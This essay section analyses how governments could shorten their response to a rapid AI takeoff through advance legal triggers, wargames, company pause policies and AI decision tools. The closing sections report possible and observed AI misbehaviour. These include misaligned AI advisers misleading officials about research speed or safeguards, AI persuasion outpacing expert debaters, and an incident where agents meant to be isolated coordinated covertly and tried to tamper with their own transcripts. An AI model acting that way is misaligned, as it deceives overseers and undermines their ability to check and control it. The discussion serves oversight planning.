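In the worked example, institutions need 13 months to respond. Much of that work doesn't depend on how the takeoff unfolds. As an illustration, the next table assumes they do nine months of it before the takeoff starts.

| Step | Months if nobody prepares | Work that can be done early | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | Regular company reports, agreed indicators | 1 |
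| Decide | 4 | A law giving an agency the power to act, agreed triggers, drafted orders | 1 |
| Implement | 6 | Monitoring equipment in data centres, trained inspectors, rehearsals | 2 |
| Total | 13 | | 4 |

The remaining four months cover work that can't be done before the window opens. Someone has to check that the evidence is real, officials have to judge whether the situation is the one they planned for, inspectors have to travel, and companies have to comply. Nobody can settle in advance whether a rival government will cooperate.

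| Months available | Slack with a 13-month response | Slack with a 4-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 14 |
| 12 | −1 | 8 |
| 9 | −4 | 5 |
| 6 | −7 | 2 |

Preparation also lets officials wait for better evidence. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, officials who can respond in four months can start as late as month 14, when AI has covered about 41% of the distance from AC to TED-AI. Without preparation, they would have to start by month 5, when AI has covered about 8%. If they start on the first day instead, they finish when AI has covered 6% of the distance with preparation, or 35% without it.

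Most of the gain from preparing disappears if one piece is missing. With reporting and equipment in place but no legal power to use them, the response takes seven months. With reporting and powers but no equipment, it takes eight. Work that takes nine months in an emergency may take years in ordinary politics. If legislation moves at the pace of the EU AI Act, a government that wants these powers by 2028 is already late.

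### What to prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives.

The first preparation is to see what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is improving and how staff oversee the systems doing the work. They could also have independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or station auditors inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare this with how American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks, and would reserve the strictest requirements for companies whose systems lead in AI research or pass some threshold of ability at it.

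The second is to be able to steer and constrain an explosion. A government could allow further development only with adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. It could agree procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research jobs, a much less drastic step than switching off a whole site. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents, fund ways to verify agreements, and clarify whether and how each would deter another from scaling up automated research.

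The third priority is adapting to the effects. Governments would need emergency plans for mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI, as well as medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. They would also need safeguards against officials or companies using AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues argue for starting now mainly because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

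They present most of the measures on their list as ones for policymakers to consider, and they don't rank them or estimate how much time each would save. Judging by the worked example, work on the legal powers and the monitoring equipment should start first, because they take longest to create. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that even people who doubt the danger have reason to prepare for a halt, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other security threats.

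One objection to preparing early is that better AI will soon be available to help, so people should wait for it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine a century of technological change happening in a decade while people think and negotiate at their usual speed. Sped up by the same factor, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

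MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to later AI systems, which will be better at solving them. They make exceptions for problems that arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to help, for opportunities that close early, and for work with a long lead time. A small group using AI to take power is an example of the first. The chance to agree on rules for sharing resources in space could close early, because countries may find it easier to agree while nobody knows who will be ahead.

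The detailed technical standards for a pause can probably wait until the window opens. To keep the response lag short, though, a legislature has to grant the power to order a pause before then, and factories have to make the necessary equipment in advance.

### What exercises have found

RAND, an American research organisation, has run many simulated AI crises. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes the one RAND reported in March 2026. In six sessions during 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security.

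In the scenario, American spies learn that China has an AI that automates software engineering, and they start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks as the AI repairs the flaws they relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible, but the attacker could also be a third party or an AI that its operators do not control.

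Many players wanted to strike quickly by sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. The players had little reliable information about the Chinese system, or even about how far comparable American models had progressed. They repeatedly said that governments needed clearer plans before such a crisis.

This complicates the case for speed, because the players had quick options, but those options were dangerous. A prepared response would be valuable partly as an alternative to them.

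Other RAND players disagreed about how much time they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Over six runs, players' advice depended on how long they thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures.

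European officials ran into a similar problem in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals launched large-scale cyberattacks using a model that the players' own government had funded. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

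Halfway through, the organisers introduced a rival model with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly published weights (the numbers needed to run a model). The government's leverage over the first developer was then of little use. A plan that relies only on contacting one company would fail in the same way.

Other RAND games show the same pattern. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players in seven sessions struggled to identify who was behind a campaign of disinformation and physical attacks in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games and recommends that lawmakers authorise emergency economic measures in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level.

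Two other games simulate the race itself. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop games while it was writing *AI 2027*, with players taking roles such as the American president, a company's leaders and the AI itself. Because the games shaped the story, they aren't independent evidence for it.

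Exercises are good at finding gaps, such as a power that nobody holds or a fact that nobody can check, but poor at measuring delays. A RAND game typically lasts two hours, and nobody in it has to draft a legal order or wait for a court. Participants' requests for a plan are also unsurprising, since organisers put them in a crisis without one.

Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, use games differently, as experiments with enough players for statistical analysis. Researchers could test advance triggers that way, by giving half the groups an agreed threshold and comparing how long each half takes to act and how often it acts wrongly.

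### How companies' advance promises have held up

AI companies have already tried deciding in advance when to pause. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect 29 months later on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

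Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone wouldn't make the world safer, because if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its tests often could neither confirm nor rule out danger. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

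Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Critics also object that the company abandoned the rule just as it was becoming likely to matter. A promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead would rarely apply in a close race, when an outside planner would most want to rely on it.

Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses is serious, and Gan's model partly supports it, since a cap that only the leader adopts raises the combined risk in that model. But the argument is an equally good reason not to rely on any company's promise. OpenAI's policy has had a similar exception since April 2025, when the company said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

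Companies' promises have worked better when keeping them required little sacrifice. OpenAI kept to its own rule when it slowed Astra, but the delay lasted only weeks. For a commitment to hold when keeping it could make a company lose its competitive position, it would have to bind competitors too, through a law or an agreement between the companies.

### Triggers written into law

Governments have long used rules that specify in advance how to respond to an event. Some of these rules lead to sanctions or a takeover, but existing AI rules mainly require paperwork.

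| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rules, 1991 | A bank's tangible equity, roughly its own money, falls to 2% of its assets | Regulators have 90 days to take over the bank or justify doing something else |
| Sanctions "snapback" in the Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | A member of the deal reports serious violations to the UN Security Council | Old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted |
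| US War Powers Resolution, 1973 | American forces enter hostilities | The president must normally withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves |
| EU AI Act | Training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations | The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties |
| California's AI transparency law, 2025 | A critical safety incident occurs | The company must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

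The snapback is the clearest case of an early decision saving time. The Security Council took nearly four years, from 2006 to 2010, to pass six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback in August 2025, and all six were back in force a month later. But the three governments had formally accused Iran in January 2020 of breaking the deal, and they acted only when the power was about to expire, so having a fast procedure didn't make them quick to use it. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

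The bank rules show how a trigger can depend on a measure that changes too late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, concluded in 2011 that the rules had not prevented large losses after 2008. The rules respond to a fall in a bank's capital, which usually happens only after the bank is in trouble. AI incidents are a similarly late signal. A measure such as the share of research that nobody has reviewed would change earlier, though companies would find it harder to count.

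Neither AI rule stops a training run automatically. To speed up the response to a takeoff, a legislature would have to give the trigger a stronger consequence, such as an automatic 30-day halt that lapses unless officials renew it.

### Objections to deciding early

Rules written early may fit the wrong danger, as the EU found when ChatGPT appeared while its AI Act was still a proposal. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date during a takeoff. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months, and a threshold would have to fall equally fast to catch equally capable models. Officials can reduce these problems by preparing general abilities, such as inspecting a company or pausing a research job, and by letting a regulator update the technical definitions without a new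 law, though this flexibility gives companies more to dispute.

People can dispute a trigger even when its wording seems clear. In 2011, American forces were still helping to bomb Libya when the 60-day limit passed, and the Obama administration argued that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities". An intelligence explosion has no precise definition, so a company with billions at stake would have plenty of room to object.

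False alarms are a separate problem. If officials check an indicator every month and it has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 18 months is about 60%. Requiring two independent indicators to agree reduces this to about 4%, but if each has a 90% chance of detecting a real takeoff, both will detect it only 81% of the time. These figures don't apply to indicators that share a source of data, because they aren't independent.

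Officials can manage this trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. They could send auditors into a company within days of seeing one indicator and order a short halt after seeing two. A false alarm would then do little harm, and officials who missed one signal would still have time to catch another.

The most serious objection to emergency powers is that governments can abuse them. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they seem if the same official can renew the power. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

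Lawmakers can limit the danger by applying the same published threshold to every company, giving courts a quick way to review orders, and requiring a legislative vote for any extension. They also have to compare these powers with what governments would do without them. RAND's players, who had no agreed plan, considered sabotage and theft, and some wanted to bypass normal procedures. A government that improvises during a takeoff would probably claim wide powers without agreed limits. But written limits work only while courts and legislatures can enforce them, and a government that controlled far more capable AI than anyone else might be able to ignore both.

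## Using AI to make decisions faster

Preparation lets people do some of the work before a takeoff. Some researchers also want to speed up the work by giving parts of it to AI, so that more monitoring, analysis, drafting and negotiation can be done in a month than is possible now. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several such tools. Forecasting systems could warn officials earlier. Negotiating systems could explore more possible deals than diplomats have time to discuss. AI inspectors could examine a rival's records and report only whether it had kept an agreement, which would ease the fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their own governments.

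Forethought argues that people can get these tools sooner by collecting training data, preparing agencies to use them, and persuading AI companies to spend computing power on them. When progress is fast, having a safeguard even a few months earlier could mean having it before the danger it addresses. Building a tool also requires less agreement than delaying a dangerous one. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find safe ways of using AI in their own work so that institutions can respond faster.

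### How much faster a response could get

Some of a response has to run at human or physical speed, however good the AI. If h is that share, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, then:

time with AI = time without AI × (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the response can never be more than 1/h times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

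Suppose a response takes 24 months and 40% of that time, or 9.6 months, is fixed, meaning AI can't shorten it. If AI does the remaining 14.4 months of work ten times as fast, that part takes about 1.4 months and the whole response takes about 11. This is 2.2 times as fast as before. If AI did its part instantly, the response would be 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the length of the same response, in months, under other assumptions.

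| Share that stays at human or physical speed | Rest is twice as fast | Rest is ten times as fast | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 16.8 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 19.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 |

Speed-ups beyond tenfold save little more time. In the 40% row, an instant AI would save only another 1.4 months, whereas cutting a quarter of the fixed work would save another 2.4 months.

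The time saved can still determine whether a response is possible. A 24-month response wouldn't finish within Gan's 18-month takeoff, but an 11-month response would if it started by month 7, when AI has covered about 12% of the distance from AC to TED-AI.

The fixed share includes votes in legislatures, court hearings, and making and installing monitoring equipment. Other steps are slow only because nobody has started on them. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for 36 hours, and software that read the inbox could have alerted someone within minutes.

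Preparation removes some of the work that AI would speed up. In the prepared four-month response described earlier, most of the remaining work depends on people. If three of the four months cannot be shortened, doing the rest ten times faster cuts the response only to 3.1 months. AI would therefore help unprepared governments most, but they may also be the least able to use it.

### Experiments with AI mediators

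In an early large test, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tried it with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Members of small groups each wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

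Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups with the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the makeup of the British population.

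Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the AI mediator produced statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. A round on one question still lasted about 15 minutes because people had to write, read and vote. If a human mediator had spent five minutes on each of two statements, the round would have lasted about 25 minutes, so the AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. A faster AI could not shorten the round noticeably, because the AI's part already took only seconds.

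*Habermolt* (2026) finds the same limit in AI mediation generally, because participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would reduce h, but by taking people out of part of the decision.

Newer models have had mixed results in live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, with five minutes to talk in each round. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though participants preferred having one. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where these shifts occurred.

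Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a different task in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

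| Condition | Groups that chose correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 | 32.6% |
| AI messages each member privately | 26 of 46 | 56.5% |
| AI messages the whole group | 26 of 46 | 56.5% |

The size of the gain is uncertain because there were few groups, and more than four in ten of the assisted groups still chose wrongly. The AI improved decisions but did not save time, since groups sent about as many messages at about the same pace with or without it.

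The hiring task had a right answer that members could reach by sharing facts, whereas dividing money among charities depends on what people value. AI may help more with the first kind of problem. Ministers in a crisis may need evidence that other departments hold, but they also have to decide which risks are worth taking. None of these experiments involved officials or rival governments, so they can't show how much AI would shorten a real negotiation.

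### Forecasting, negotiation and verification

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes a tool that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine and as well as superforecasters, people who consistently beat others in forecasting contests. Another tool would let officials explore the likely consequences of a decision before they make it. Both are designs, and nobody has shown that they would work during a takeoff.

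Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. A government could use such a system to estimate when a company will reach a milestone. Researchers can score predictions about experiments within weeks, but a takeoff happens at most once. A good record of predicting experiments is weak evidence that a system can predict a takeoff, because the conditions that produced the record may no longer hold.

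*Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, part of the same series, includes a sketch in which AI delegates bargain through a neutral system and bring a proposal back to the people they represent. Faster bargaining wouldn't remove the reasons for bluffing. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a deal is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Two governments with secret estimates of their own AI lead would face a similar problem.

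In the verification sketch, two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. It reviews one side's records, gives both sides the same report and then deletes the data. The sketch rates this as technically difficult, because the auditor may have to be very reliable to be useful. Both governments would also have to trust the auditor's software and the chips it ran on, and people would need time to check them.

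### How quickly governments adopt AI

Governments would still have to adopt even proven tools. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) found that private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. She attributes the gap to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, legal requirements, and incentives that punish officials for a failed experiment more than they reward a successful one.

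Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI adoption had accelerated in recent years but was still concentrated in a few large agencies. An agency without AI tools at the start of a takeoff would have to buy them, get them approved and train its staff before saving any time. If that took three months, the 11-month response would take 14 months.

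Vaintrob worries more that governments that delay adopting AI will later rush. In a crisis, agencies might skip security checks and testing just when the available systems are most capable and most dangerous. She suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice, and making it easier to buy systems that have already passed security checks. She also warns that early adoption could make officials too comfortable with AI, or so dependent on the companies that supply it that they regulate them less well.

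### Whether officials could trust the advice

If the AI systems in a takeoff are misaligned, officials who ask AI what to do may be asking the systems they are trying to control. Those systems could understate how fast research was moving, or recommend another month of study. In Kokotajlo's second scenario about economic growth, the point of no return passes when an AI convinces officials that their safeguards are good enough.

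AI is already persuasive enough for this to be a practical concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared and could win cash bonuses, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

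AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters did after coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

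These participants were volunteers in online surveys, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. Officials have colleagues, expert staff and time to check what an AI tells them. AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, but that would help little if an official had signed an order the same afternoon.

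In the experiment on charities, the AI's job was to help people reach agreement, but it also influenced where the money went, and people trusted the process more. An AI adviser could therefore steer officials' decisions without any hidden aim, and their satisfaction with the process would not be evidence that it had not influenced them.

Limiting the AI to human speed would remove much of its persuasive advantage, but also the time savings that made it attractive. It might be better to let the AI monitor and analyze quickly, but give the decision-maker only a short brief with sources that staff can check. Nobody has tested whether this works, and a short brief can still mislead by what it leaves out.

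Another reply is to take advice from older models that have a long track record and are too weak to carry out a complicated deception. Because AI can speed up only part of the response, using older models adds less delay than it might seem. If an older model speeds up its share of the 24-month response threefold instead of tenfold, the response takes 14.4 months instead of 11. But in an 18-month takeoff, officials would have to start about three and a half months in, instead of seven. Older models may also fail to understand the newest research, and they fall further behind as the takeoff speeds up.

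Officials could also ask models from several companies the same question. If three models each miss a deception 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If half of each model's errors come from a shared weakness, all three miss it about once in 20 cases. A commenter on the coordination sketches raised this risk for negotiation tools built on the same kind of model. The models might also cooperate with each other. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, and some tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

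Narrow tools are the most convincing of the three replies. In the hiring experiment, the AI had no access to the candidates' ratings, and so no independent basis for favouring anyone, yet groups still did better with it. An AI that flags unusual electricity use at a data centre, or finds contradictions in a draft order, produces results that people can check faster than they could do the work themselves. A narrow tool has less room to steer decisions, but it still directs officials' attention by flagging some sites and ignoring others.

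These safeguards could make AI useful for much of the reading, drafting and monitoring in a response, provided agencies had tested the tools beforehand. The safeguards are much weaker when AI judges whether a more capable model is safe to train or whether a pause can end, because people can't easily check its answers and an error might be irreversible. If officials made those judgements themselves, they would have to include the time taken in h.
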